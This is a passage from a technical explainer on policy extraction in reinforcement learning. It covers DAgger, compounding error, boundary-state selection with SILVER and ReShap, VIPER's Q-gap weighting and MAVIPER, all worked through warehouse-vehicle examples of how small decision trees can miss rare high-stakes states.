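These trees avoid the problem that rare states pose for ordinary extraction, because they are fitted to the states of the model rather than to records of a running agent, and the top tree has to classify every state correctly. This includes a state that the agent meets once in a million steps. However, the trees grow when the dangers are complicated, as they did in a grid world with many holes close together. As future work, Rieder and colleagues propose compact explanations for the states that a trained policy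 visits often. That could make the trees shorter, but it would favour frequent states again.

The hierarchy explains only the shield, so a policy extractor can use its classes to decide which states to collect and protect, but still has to fit a student to the teacher's actions. The definition of risk assumes that the safest possible policy takes over after the action. A state can therefore count as safe because a perfect driver would still stop in time, even though this teacher would not. To explain a teacher, it is better to compute the probability of a violation if the teacher keeps acting, which the same kind of model checking can do. The threshold also needs care. With ε = 0.075, the value in the paper's grid-world experiments, an action with a 7% risk counts as safe, and two actions with risks of 7.4% and 7.6% make a state critical although the choice between them hardly matters.

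The computation needs a model of the environment with discrete states and actions, and small trees usually require an expert to supply useful features, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The classes are also only as accurate as the model. On the three-lane highway, the shield allowed no risk, but a few crashes still happened in training because the model did not exactly match the simulator.

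| Way of finding high-stakes states | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps or variance of Q-values | A learned Q-function, or V and one simulated step per action | Harms outside the reward, dangers the teacher misjudges |
| Low entropy | Action probabilities from a teacher trained to stay random | The same, and it fails for deterministic teachers |
| Log-probability gap | Action probabilities | The same, and its scale depends on the training method |
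| Branching rollouts | A simulator that can return to a state, and much computing | Harms outside the reward, unlikely accidents |
| Cost critic | A record of harm with enough examples | Harms that nobody recorded |
| Expert rules | Knowledge of the domain and features to express it | Situations that nobody imagined |
| Risk classes | A model, a formal safety property and a threshold | Anything the model or the property leaves out |

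Since these gaps differ, it makes sense to keep every state that either an inside or an outside measure selects, and to examine separately the states on which the measures disagree. If a state is critical under the safety property but has a small Q-gap between the teacher's best and worst actions, either the reward omits the harm or the teacher has not learned that the state is dangerous. States with the crouching people would be among these, provided that the model represents the people.

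## Collecting the states: teacher rollouts, DAgger and selected boundary states

Scoring states by their stakes only helps if the dataset contains the high-stakes states. An engineer can record the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes, let the student act and label the states it visits with the teacher's actions, or select states near the points where the teacher switches from one action to another. These methods produce different datasets from the same teacher, and small trees fitted to them can represent its policy quite differently.

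### Recording the teacher, and compounding error

Teacher rollouts label each state the teacher visited with the action it took there. This makes them the natural basis for an explanation, and recent work such as Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees still relies on them. However, problems arise when the student has to act.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle drives down an aisle in ten steps. At step 5 the floor slopes, and a vehicle that goes straight there slides one position to the right. The teacher senses the slope and steers left, so it stays in the centre. The student is a decision tree whose only input is the vehicle's position, where 0 is the centre and 1 is one position to the right. A hundred teacher runs produce 1,000 records, all at position 0. The teacher drives straight in 900 of them and steers left in 100. Because the position never varies, the tree has nothing to split on and becomes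 a single leaf that always outputs "straight", which matches 90% of the records.

When this tree drives, it slides to position 1 after step 5 and stays there. The teacher would steer left at step 5 and in all five states that follow, so the tree makes six mistakes in ten steps and its agreement with the teacher drops to 40%. The first mistake took it into states missing from the data, where it made five more, a problem called compounding error. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the same problem in a racing game. A simple controller learned to predict a person's steering, and its errors were about as small on held-out data as on the training data. It still failed three or four times per lap, and more data from the same driver didn't help.

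The cost of copying can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let T be the number of steps, let ε<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher in the states the teacher meets at step t, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the student is in the same states as the teacher, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε<sub>t</sub>. After that, in the worst case, every remaining step goes wrong too:

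$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

If mistakes didn't affect later states, the expected number would be Tε. In the sloping aisle, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 10. The first sum gives the 6 mistakes that the tree makes, because the only disagreement in the teacher's states comes at step 5. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established the quadratic bound, and some problems reach it. A tree with high fidelity can therefore still make many mistakes. The earlier tree that never brakes for anyone disagreed with its teacher in 98 of 100,000 states. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that rate would give about one mistake if mistakes didn't affect later states, but the bound allows 980.

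*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the student's gap to the teacher can grow linearly rather than quadratically with episode length when the teacher is deterministic and the student uses the same rule at every step. The student must be fitted with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the teacher's action a low probability. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and the game Beamrider, longer episodes did not widen the gap. Its main results, however, assume that the set of possible students includes the teacher itself. A readable tree cannot come close to reproducing a neural network exactly, and the tree in the sloping aisle doesn't have the slope as an input. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reviews later work in which error amplification returns once this assumption fails, so the warning about quadratic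 growth still applies to policy extraction.

### DAgger, line by line

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the student make its mistakes while the teacher is there to correct them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the following algorithm, with π\* as the teacher and $\hat\pi_i$ as the student in round i:

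1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any initial student $\hat\pi_1$.
3. In round i, form a driver $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step it takes the teacher's action with probability β<sub>i</sub> and the student's action otherwise.
4. Let this driver act for episodes of T steps.
5. Record every state it visits, together with the action the teacher would take there.
6. Add these records to D.
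7. Fit the next student to the whole of D.
8. After N rounds, return the student that does best in validation.

β<sub>1</sub> is usually 1, so the first round is a plain teacher rollout. In the simplest version, β is 0 in every later round, so the student chooses every action and the teacher only supplies labels.

In the sloping aisle, round 1 produces the 1,000 records and the single-leaf tree described above. In round 2, that tree controls the agent for 100 runs. The teacher labels the 500 states visited at position 0 "straight" 400 times and "steer left" 100 times, and labels all 500 states visited at position 1 "steer left". D now holds 1,500 records at position 0, of which 1,300 are labelled "straight", and 500 at position 1. The new tree splits on position, so the agent drives straight in the centre and steers left when it is right of the centre. It still slides at step 5 but steers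 back at step 6.

| Tree | Agreement in the teacher's states | Agreement in its own states | Mistakes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 90% | 40% | 6 |
| After round 2 | 90% | 90% | 1 |

A test on the teacher's states would show no difference between these trees.

The racing game gave the same result on a larger scale. Ross and colleagues collected about 1,000 records per round, and after 15 rounds the student no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A student trained on its runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the records had no examples of what to do there. DAgger's students got stuck too, but the teacher labelled those states and later students learned to get out.

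### The guarantee

The main guarantee says that, with enough rounds, at least one student in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here J is the expected total cost of an episode, so lower is better, and O(1) is a remainder that doesn't grow with T. ε<sub>N</sub> is the lowest average disagreement with the teacher that any single student can achieve over the states from all N rounds. u is the most that one departure from the teacher's action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT.

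In the argument, the teacher first controls a whole episode, then hands its steps over to the student one at a time. Each handover changes the expected cost by the teacher's Q-value for the student's action minus its Q-value for its own action. This difference is zero where the two actions agree and at most u where they disagree. Over T handovers, the expected cost therefore rises by at most uTε, with ε now measured in the states the student itself reaches. As long as u is small, this bound avoids growing with the square of the horizon T.

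But u is a worst-case Q-gap, between the teacher's action and any alternative. In the warehouse table it is 3 points in the clear aisle and 200 with a person between the shelves. One dangerous state that the student visits is enough to make u large everywhere in the bound. If no one can recover from the mistake, u can grow in proportion to T, and the cost is quadratic again. (The version of DAgger behind VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, puts the Q-values into the loss instead.)

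The term ε<sub>N</sub> is also a problem. It is an average, so rare states barely affect it, and a small tree may be unable to make it small. In the sloping aisle it stays at 10% after two rounds because the tree can't detect the slope. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this misspecification error, which neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce. The proof also requires a "no-regret" learning method, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed student. This has not been proven for greedy tree growing. Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well anyway, so for trees the bound is useful for explaining what matters, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Since the bound guarantees only that at least one student in the sequence is good, an engineer should keep all of them and compare them on runs where each student controls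 the agent.

### More blunders, but no more people

Running more rounds of DAgger doesn't make people enter the aisle more often, so states with a person in the aisle remain about 0.1% of the data. DAgger can add a new kind of person state, in which the student has braked late and the vehicle is too close and too fast. But it collects these states only when someone happens to be in the aisle, so getting enough of them requires a deliberate search for rare events.

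Frequencies in the combined dataset also depend heavily on accident. In the example, a quarter of the 2,000 records come from position 1, where the teacher never goes and the new tree spends one step in ten. Ross and colleagues suspect a similar effect in Super Mario Bros., where early students produced many records of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the teacher act part of the time in early rounds got him unstuck and made the data more varied, but it raised the average distance per stage only slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. The effect could be larger for a tree with few leaves, because hundreds of records of one unimportant situation would compete for those leaves with the records of the person in the aisle.

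### Labels from places the teacher never goes

DAgger needs a teacher that can supply an action for any state, as *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) points out. A neural network always outputs something, but in a state unlike any it trained on, that output may mean very little.

The clearest measurements come from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about a network that drives a vehicle. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026), a small student model wrote answers and three larger teacher models supplied the learning signal. According to an automatic check of the answers, all three teachers often pushed the student in the wrong direction, and the problem grew with teacher size. This is probably because a stronger teacher would rarely write what the student wrote, so it was evaluating text very different from its own.

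A label that is right for the teacher can also mislead a student that lacks the teacher's information. In *VLX-Go* (2026), where a robot learns to follow a person, the labels come from a program that knows everybody's true position. Some of these labels taught the robot to speed up without any visual evidence, and collisions rose sharply. The remedy was a filter that keeps, for instance, recovery states in which the person still appears in the robot's recent observations.

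A tree can also mislead as an explanation, even if every label is correct. The second tree in the sloping aisle has the rule that the vehicle steers left when it is right of the centre. The teacher never leaves the centre, so nobody watching it would see this. The tree also omits that the teacher steers against the slope. A reader would conclude that the vehicle tends to slide and then corrects itself, which is true only of the student.

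That branch still correctly describes what the teacher would do if something pushed the vehicle to the right. Safety reviewers may want to know this, because a wet floor could push it there. An engineer can test the branch by placing the teacher in that state in a simulator and letting it finish the run. The branch describes a real ability if the vehicle returns to the centre, but the label was noise if the vehicle wanders about. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a similar procedure in AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger, where the student begins an episode and the teacher completes it.

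It also helps to store with each record which policy was controlling the agent. The tree can then show how many of each leaf's records come from the teacher's own runs. A leaf with none describes hypothetical behaviour, and the tree should label it as such.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAgger in this way, fitting a tree to a mixture of states from the agent and from the tree and turning its branches into written explanations. They acknowledge that these explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That argument is reasonable for predicting which room a rescue robot will enter next, but weak for accidents, because a tree that is useful in most situations can still be wrong about the rare one in which somebody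 gets hurt.

### Asking only in risky or novel states

Several variants of DAgger choose when to involve the teacher. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) objects that the original lets the student act even when its action is highly unsafe. SafeDAgger gives the teacher control when the student's action would differ too much from the teacher's. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeDAgger to reduce the number of handovers, because each one interrupts a human supervisor. ThriftyDAgger, by the same group, works within a budget of interventions and requests help only in states that are novel (the student has no behaviour there to imitate) or risky (the student is unlikely to complete the task). In *HG-DAgger* the human has full control while demonstrating, partly because people give worse labels when their commands don't move the machine.

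Most of these reasons for limiting queries apply to human teachers. *ASkDAgger*, a more recent variant, names human teaching effort as the bottleneck. In policy extraction, the teacher is usually a network that answers in a fraction of a second. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects, ran 33 rounds of DAgger in 33,440 simulated environments and collected about 70.6 million transitions with labels from a trained teacher. When labels are this easy to get, there is little point in limiting queries, but it makes sense again if the teacher is slow or expensive to run, as a large language model or a planning program can be.

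When the student drives a real machine, safety is a good reason for the teacher to take over whenever the student is about to do something dangerous. In a simulator, these takeovers are counterproductive because the dataset will lack the late-braking states that were the reason for using DAgger.

A human supervisor usually knows what to do in a situation that is new to the robot, so novelty is a good reason to ask for a label. When the teacher is a network, novelty is almost a reason not to ask, because the situation may be new to the network too, and its answer may then be at its least reliable. A novelty score is still useful as a warning attached to the label. Skipping a state is also a crude form of weighting, since it gives the state a weight of zero. When labels are easy to get, it is better to label every state and set the weights explicitly.

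### SILVER: fitting only the boundary

Much of a tree's content lies in its thresholds, so it is tempting to collect only states near the points where the teacher changes its action. SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, does this with Shapley values, a tool from game theory that divides a result among the players who contributed to it. Here the players are the n features of a state, and the result is the policy's output. The share of feature i is

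$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where N is the set of all features and v(C) is the policy's expected output if only the features in C are known. The formula averages how much the output changes when feature i joins the others, over all the orders in which they could join.

Each recorded state becomes a list of n Shapley values. SILVER sorts these lists into as many clusters as there are actions. It then finds boundary points, which lie about equally far from two cluster centres, maps them back to states and fits a student to those states alone. The original version was for simple tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and inferred each action label from the clusters. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, explain that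 this fails with more actions because a point may lie near several clusters at once, and distance then no longer shows which action the teacher would take. Their extension takes the label from the teacher instead.

Better labels don't fix the choice of states. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so the extension forms nine clusters and obtains 36 boundary points from the 36 pairs. The entire policy is then extracted from those 36 records. The teacher doesn't necessarily change its action at these points, because the clustering doesn't use the teacher's choice of action. If a teacher always took the same action, it would have no decision boundaries, but the method could still divide its states into nine clusters and find 36 points between them.

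The reconstructed states may not resemble real ones either. A point halfway between two clusters may not match the Shapley values of any state the teacher visited, so users should check that a reconstructed state can occur before querying the teacher on it.

### Why ReShap went back to every visited state

ReShap, which has the same lead author as SILVER, drops SILVER's selection step. It fits the student to every state the teacher visits and uses Shapley values only to show which features matter. Qian and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, the labels are the teacher's own actions, whereas SILVER's labels come from clusters and may not match what the teacher does. Second, the full set of states covers the region the agent encounters, which a few selected points do not.

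The objection about labels applies to the original SILVER but not to the extension, which already takes its labels from the teacher. The remaining reason, coverage, is convincing for ordinary behaviour. For rare behaviour it brings back the original problem, because each state again counts as often as it occurs. One of the ReShap teachers for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf. The tree matches those runs perfectly but doesn't show what the agent would do in other states.

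The only direct comparison between the two methods is in an appendix. It uses the pole-balancing task, with 200 episodes of data from each of three teachers and a linear formula as the student. The methods performed comparably over 100 test episodes. This is weak evidence because the task has only two actions, and the comparison doesn't include decision trees or a separate test on rare states.

For one teacher, the SILVER and ReShap students keep the pole up about equally well, but their formulas describe the teacher differently. SILVER's formula gives equal weight to the pole's angle and the speed at which it tilts, while ReShap's gives the angle about 6.5 times as much weight as the speed. The test can't show which formula describes the teacher more accurately.

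### Near a boundary is not the same as high-stakes

If the teacher chooses by Q-values, its two best actions are worth the same at a boundary, so by its estimate it doesn't matter which it takes. Being close to a boundary therefore says little about the stakes, as the four warehouse states from the previous section show. The clear aisle is close to a boundary, with 100 points for driving on and 98 for braking, and almost nothing depends on the choice. The state with a person between the shelves is far from one, because braking beats the next best action by 120 points. A method that collects only boundary states would include the clear aisle and leave out the state with the person.

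A boundary state can also be a high-stakes state. With two people ahead and a free lane on the left, braking and steering left are tied at 90, so the state lies exactly on a boundary, and the other two actions are disastrous. A more worrying case is when the teacher's values are wrong. The teacher brakes for people who are standing but drives on for some who are crouching, so it must switch somewhere between the two postures. At that point the teacher gives driving on and braking equal value, even though a person's life depends on the choice. Such boundary states are worth finding, but distinguishing them from harmless ones requires a measure of harm independent of the teacher.

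Boundary states are most useful for setting a threshold precisely, once an engineer knows which threshold matters. Suppose that in the recorded data the teacher drives on when a person is eight metres ahead and brakes when the person is four metres ahead. A tree would typically split at six metres, although the teacher may not brake until five. The engineer can place the vehicle six metres from the person in a simulator, check whether the teacher brakes, and keep halving the interval that contains the switch. If the teacher switches only once between eight and four metres, five checks narrow the interval from four metres to about 12 centimetres.

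### Matching the method to the purpose

If the student will replace the teacher, DAgger in a simulator is the best default, because the student has to recover from its own mistakes. Teacher rollouts alone may be enough when episodes are short or any mistake is easy to undo.

If the student is meant to explain the teacher, the teacher's own runs should form the main dataset. Engineers can still use DAgger states to answer questions about unusual situations, preferably in a separate tree or in leaves marked as hypothetical. Boundary states should supplement either dataset around the few thresholds that determine whether somebody gets hurt, but a tree fitted to them alone is a poor guide to how the agent normally behaves.

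Whatever the mixture, it is useful to store the batches separately, because their records may deserve extra weight for different reasons and in different amounts. For example, a record of a person in the aisle may come from a teacher run, a student's mistake or a state that an engineer constructed.

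## Weighting states by the Q-gap

Even a dataset that includes the person in the aisle has a thousand times as many records of empty aisles, so we must also decide how much each record should count. VIPER, the extraction algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, uses the teacher's Q-values to weight each record in proportion to the return that a wrong action could lose in that state. The derivation of this weight also shows how the two records of crouching people can end up with no weight.

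### Charging a mistake by what it costs

In plain imitation, every disagreement with the teacher costs the student the same. Bastani and colleagues charge for the consequences instead. With π\* as the teacher and $\hat\pi$ as the student, the loss in state s at step t is

$$\ell_t(s,\hat\pi) = V_t^{\pi^*}(s) - Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,\hat\pi(s))$$

The Q-gap is the return lost if the student picks one action and the teacher then takes over again. A needless stop loses a point or two, while running into someone loses a great deal. If the student's action is better than the teacher's, the Q-gap is negative.

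Added up over an episode, these one-step losses equal the whole difference in return between teacher and student:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\hat\pi}}\big[\ell_t(s,\hat\pi)\big] = J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)$$

Here J is the expected total cost, which is the return with its sign reversed, and the states s are those that the student reaches when it acts. The proof splits the Q-value into the reward in the current state and the teacher's value in the next one. On average, each step then contributes

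$$V_t^{\pi^*}(s_t) - R(s_t) - V_{t+1}^{\pi^*}(s_{t+1})$$

The value subtracted at one step reappears with a plus sign at the next, and the two cancel. What remains is the teacher's expected return from the starting state minus the rewards that the student collects. (Anyone who checks the printed proof should know that it has 1/T in places where T is correct.)

The sum runs over the student's own states, so it is consistent with the earlier warning about a student that drives slightly too fast at every step, with a small gap each time, and ends in a collision. The speeding student eventually reaches a state in which braking would only just prevent the collision, and its loss there is large. Adding up losses over the teacher's states instead would miss that state, and the equation would no longer hold.

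### A corridor with two students

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to illustrate the difference between disagreement and loss. In a version with 30 steps, the states form a row numbered from −9 to 9, and the agent starts at 0. The right end gives a reward of 29.5 (30 minus a constant α, here 0.5), and the left end gives none. One step before the left end, an exit leads down to a reward of 30. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. There are only two possible students, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

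| Student | Disagreement with the teacher | Return | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1/30 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 29/30 | 29.5 | 0.017 |

The first student copies the teacher until the one moment that counts, then walks past the exit. The second does almost everything differently and collects nearly the full reward. Its loss is tiny because most steps to the right do no lasting harm: if the teacher took over, it would have time to turn round and reach the exit. Only the step into the right-hand end is final, and that costs 0.5. (The two fractions are the paper's own count. The agent has reached the end state after ten steps, and counting only those gives 1/10 against 9/10.)

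### From the loss to a weight

A program that grows trees can't use this loss directly. It needs one fixed weight per record, whereas the loss depends on which action the student takes, and there is no student until the tree exists. VIPER therefore assumes the worst possible action,

$$\tilde\ell_t(s) = V_t^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

and charges the student this amount whenever it disagrees with the teacher. The charge is never lower than the true loss, so a student with little weighted disagreement in its own states can't lose much return.

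In the corridor, this assumption gives the worse student the lower loss. Taking an action that a state does not offer ends the episode without reward, and "down" is such an action everywhere except at the exit. The lowest Q-value is therefore 0, and the weight is 30, in every state where a student disagrees with the teacher. Always going right disagrees in nine states, for a total of 270. Always going left disagrees in one, for a total of 30, so it has the lower weighted loss even though it earns nothing and has the higher exact loss. If the minimum covers only left and right, the actions these students can take, the totals become 0.5 for always going right and 30 for always going left, which matches the ranking by exact loss. The paper's theorem about the corridor concerns the exact loss, so this example does not contradict it. But the example is another reason to leave impossible and absurd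 actions out of the comparison.

To apply the weights, VIPER draws a new dataset from the old one, picking each record with probability

$$p(s,a) \propto \tilde\ell(s)$$

and fits CART to the result. On average, this has the same effect as multiplying each record's share of the loss by its weight. A published reimplementation of the method of Bastani and colleagues passes the weights straight to scikit-learn, which avoids the luck of the draw. The rest of VIPER is DAgger with the teacher in control in the first round only. If the teacher supplies action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities in their place.

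The weights also tighten DAgger's guarantee. For an idealised version of the algorithm, which excludes decision trees, at least one student in the sequence satisfies with high probability

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\,\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

The middle term of DAgger's bound is uTε<sub>N</sub>, where u is the largest Q-gap in any state and ε<sub>N</sub> is the unweighted rate of disagreement. In the new bound, ε<sub>N</sub> weights each disagreement by the Q-gap of its own state. Suppose a wrong action loses at most 1 point in a clear aisle and 99 points with a person ahead, and an episode has 1,000 steps. For a student that errs in ten clear-aisle states, DAgger's term is 990 and the weighted one is 10. For a student that errs only in the single state with a person ahead, both are 99. As Bastani and colleagues point out, the new bound is tighter only for students that are accurate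 in the high-gap states.

The theorem requires too many rounds to follow in practice. The number grows with the square of the product of the largest weight and T, which in this example is about ten billion before constants and logarithms. VIPER ran for 80 rounds in its main experiment.

### A tenth of the nodes in Pong

That 2018 experiment used the Atari game Pong. The teacher was a deep Q-network that scored a perfect 21, and the students took as input seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16, using both VIPER and DAgger with unweighted disagreement with the teacher, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

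| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because the weights favour accuracy in critical states. This is plausible for Pong, where the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball flies away from it. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and it covers only one game. A reviewer of the paper asked exactly why the plain trees are larger, and how common problems with such critical states are. The published version leaves both questions largely open. The reimplementation offers some support. Its author found that the weights improved performance in a simplified Pong, and so did letting the teacher act only in the first round.

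A smaller tree also isn't necessarily readable. Nobody can take in 769 nodes at a glance, and a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for a simulated running robot had 9,757. The Pong result suggests that the weights help a student of thirty nodes make good use of them, and the tree that scored 0 shows how well a tree that small can play this game.

### The records that lose all their weight

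The warehouse data show how strong the weights are. For simplicity, suppose the vehicle has two actions, driving on and braking. In an ordinary state, driving on is worth 10 and braking is worth 9. With a person ahead, driving on is worth −90 and braking is still worth 9.

| Records | Number | Weight of each | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle, teacher drives on | 99,900 | 1 | 99.9% | 91.1% |
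| Person ahead, teacher brakes | 98 | 99 | 0.098% | 8.9% |
| Person crouching, teacher drives on | 2 | 0 | 0.002% | 0% |

States with a person make up 0.1% of the data but get about 8.9% of the weight, enough to change which rules the tree keeps. In the earlier example, a rule about speed corrected 500 errors and was chosen over the rule about people. If a speed error loses one point, the rule about people removes about nineteen times as much weighted error as the speed rule.

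The problem is in the last row of the table, where the teacher takes the worst available action for the two crouching people. V is the value of the teacher's action, so V and the lowest Q-value are both −90, and their difference is zero. VIPER will therefore never draw these two records, and no tree it grows can contain a rule based on them, however many leaves it has. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since a thousand such records would also have a combined weight of zero.

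The weight is zero because VIPER's loss measures return lost relative to the teacher, and a student can't do worse than a teacher that has already chosen the worst action. Here the student would gain 99 points by braking. Ignoring these records is harmless and probably beneficial if the student is going to replace the teacher, but if the student is meant to explain the teacher, it discards the most important information in the data. The weighting also gives too little weight, relative to the stakes, to every state where the teacher's action is poor but not the worst, because V is then close to the minimum Q-value. It therefore removes more of the teacher's errors from the explanation when the Q-values identify those errors better.

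The simplest fix is to replace V with the highest Q-value in the state, which gives the gap between the state's highest and lowest Q-values. This gap measures the stakes regardless of what the teacher does. Whether it helps depends on where the Q-values come from.

| Q-values for a crouching person | V − lowest | Highest − lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: driving on −90, braking 9 | 0 | 99 |
| Teacher's mistaken estimate: driving on 10, braking 9 | 1 | 1 |

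Weighting works well when the Q-values are correct. A separate leaf for crouching people then removes two errors with a combined weight of 198, or 0.18% of the total. Without weights it removed only 0.002%, so the leaf now survives a pruning penalty about ninety times as high. With the teacher's own mistaken Q-values, both formulas give the two crouching-person records the same weight as an empty aisle. These records then have less influence than they had without weighting, because the other person records have become heavier.

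The two formulas are easy to confuse. The original paper subtracts the lowest Q-value from V, but the reimplementation describes its weight as the highest minus the lowest Q-value, and the original paper's reviewer read the formula the same way. The formulas agree for a teacher that always takes the action with its own highest Q-value, such as the deep Q-network in Pong, and neither can reveal a mistake that doesn't show in the teacher's Q-values. They differ when one network picks the actions and a separate network, called a critic, estimates their values, or when the Q-values come from outside the teacher, for example from simulated rollouts that record the collision.

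For an explanation, the safest choice is therefore the highest-minus-lowest gap with values from outside the teacher. It also makes sense to compute

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi^*(s))$$

for every record and to read through the states where this is large. According to the Q-values, these are the teacher's mistakes. Some will turn out to be errors in the Q-values instead, but a list of fifty suspicious states is short enough to check by hand, and a reader of the tree should know about any that are genuine.

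### Errors in the Q-values

The minimum in VIPER's weight usually belongs to an action that the teacher avoids and therefore has little data on. Taking a minimum also adds a bias, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose nine actions are equally valuable, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is then about 15 points, although the true gap is zero. With two actions, it would be under 6. A game with many actions can therefore look more dangerous than one with few just because it has more noisy estimates.

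Large critic errors do more harm than many small ones. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns braking a value of −90 in 1,000 of the clear-aisle states, perhaps because the vehicle never braked there during training. Each of these states then has a weight of 100. Together they account for nearly half the total weight, and the share held by states with a person falls from 8.9% to under 5%. A small tree might then use its leaves to distinguish two kinds of empty aisle.

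Underestimated weights are harder to notice than inflated ones. An inflated weight puts a state at the top of the list, where somebody may look at it, but a state whose danger the critic underestimates stays near the bottom, among 99,900 harmless ones. Rollouts from a sample of low-weight states can find it. Comparing two separately trained critics takes less computation, and if their estimates of the gap in a state differ widely, the weight is unreliable. However, critics trained on the same experience can make the same error, which this comparison would miss.

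### Stakes that depend on other agents

With several agents, the Q-value of an action also depends on what the others do. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extracted one tree per agent from teams of trained networks and tried two ways of handling this. Their simpler method, IVIPER, assumes that all the other agents act as their teachers would. MAVIPER averages over the other agents' possible actions:

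$$\tilde\ell_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i(x,\pi_i^*(x),a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x,a_i,a_{-i})\Big]$$

Here x denotes the combined observations of all agents, a<sub>i</sub> the action of agent i, and a<sub>−i</sub> the actions of the other agents.

Suppose two vehicles approach a crossing. For the first, waiting is worth 9, and driving on is worth 10 if the second vehicle waits and −90 if it doesn't. Both teachers wait. IVIPER assumes the second vehicle waits, so the first can't lose anything by driving on, and the state has a weight of zero. MAVIPER also includes the case in which the second vehicle drives, where driving on is worth 99 less than waiting. If both cases count equally, the weight is 49.5. The second case matters because a small tree will soon replace the second vehicle's teacher, and the tree may not wait.

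Like VIPER, however, MAVIPER can give too little weight to a state where the teacher acts badly. When the first teacher drives on, trusting the other vehicle to wait, the state's weight is 1 if the other vehicle waits and 0 if they collide. The average is 0.5, which is even lower than the weight of an empty aisle. Using the highest Q-value instead of the teacher's would raise the average to 50.

Milani and colleagues tested trees with a depth of at most 6 in three simple simulated worlds. In one, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is real. With trees of depth 4 and against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded 33% of the time and MAVIPER's 77%. The weights explain only part of this difference, because MAVIPER also grows the trees together and considers what the other trees are likely to predict. Performance fell when Milani and colleagues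 put IVIPER's weights back into MAVIPER, and also when they removed the predictions.

The MAVIPER paper evaluates its trees by their success at the task and states that it does not measure their similarity to the teachers. MAVIPER drops a record from the fit when too few of the agents' trees are likely to predict their teachers' actions there, because one agent acting correctly achieves little if its teammates don't. This is sensible for trees that will replace the teachers, but in an explanation it removes the situations that the trees copy worst, which may well include the near-collision at the crossing.

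### Low value is not high stakes

Some recent methods use value in a cruder way, by looking for states where the expected return is low. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the state space into cells around chosen centre points, so that each state belongs to its nearest centre. (Mathematicians call such a division a Voronoi diagram.) Within each cell, the student is a simple linear formula. The method starts with one cell and repeats the following steps:

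1. Fit the formula in every cell to the teacher's recorded actions.
2. In each cell, find the states that lie beyond a set distance from the centre.
3. Ask the teacher's critic for the value of the student's action in each of these states, and keep the lowest-valued share.
4. Group the states that remain into clusters and make the cluster centres the centres of new cells.

Deproost and colleagues compared this with a version that places new centres at random. The returns below are averages over 20 runs.

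| Task | Teacher's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Formulas, critic | Formulas, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

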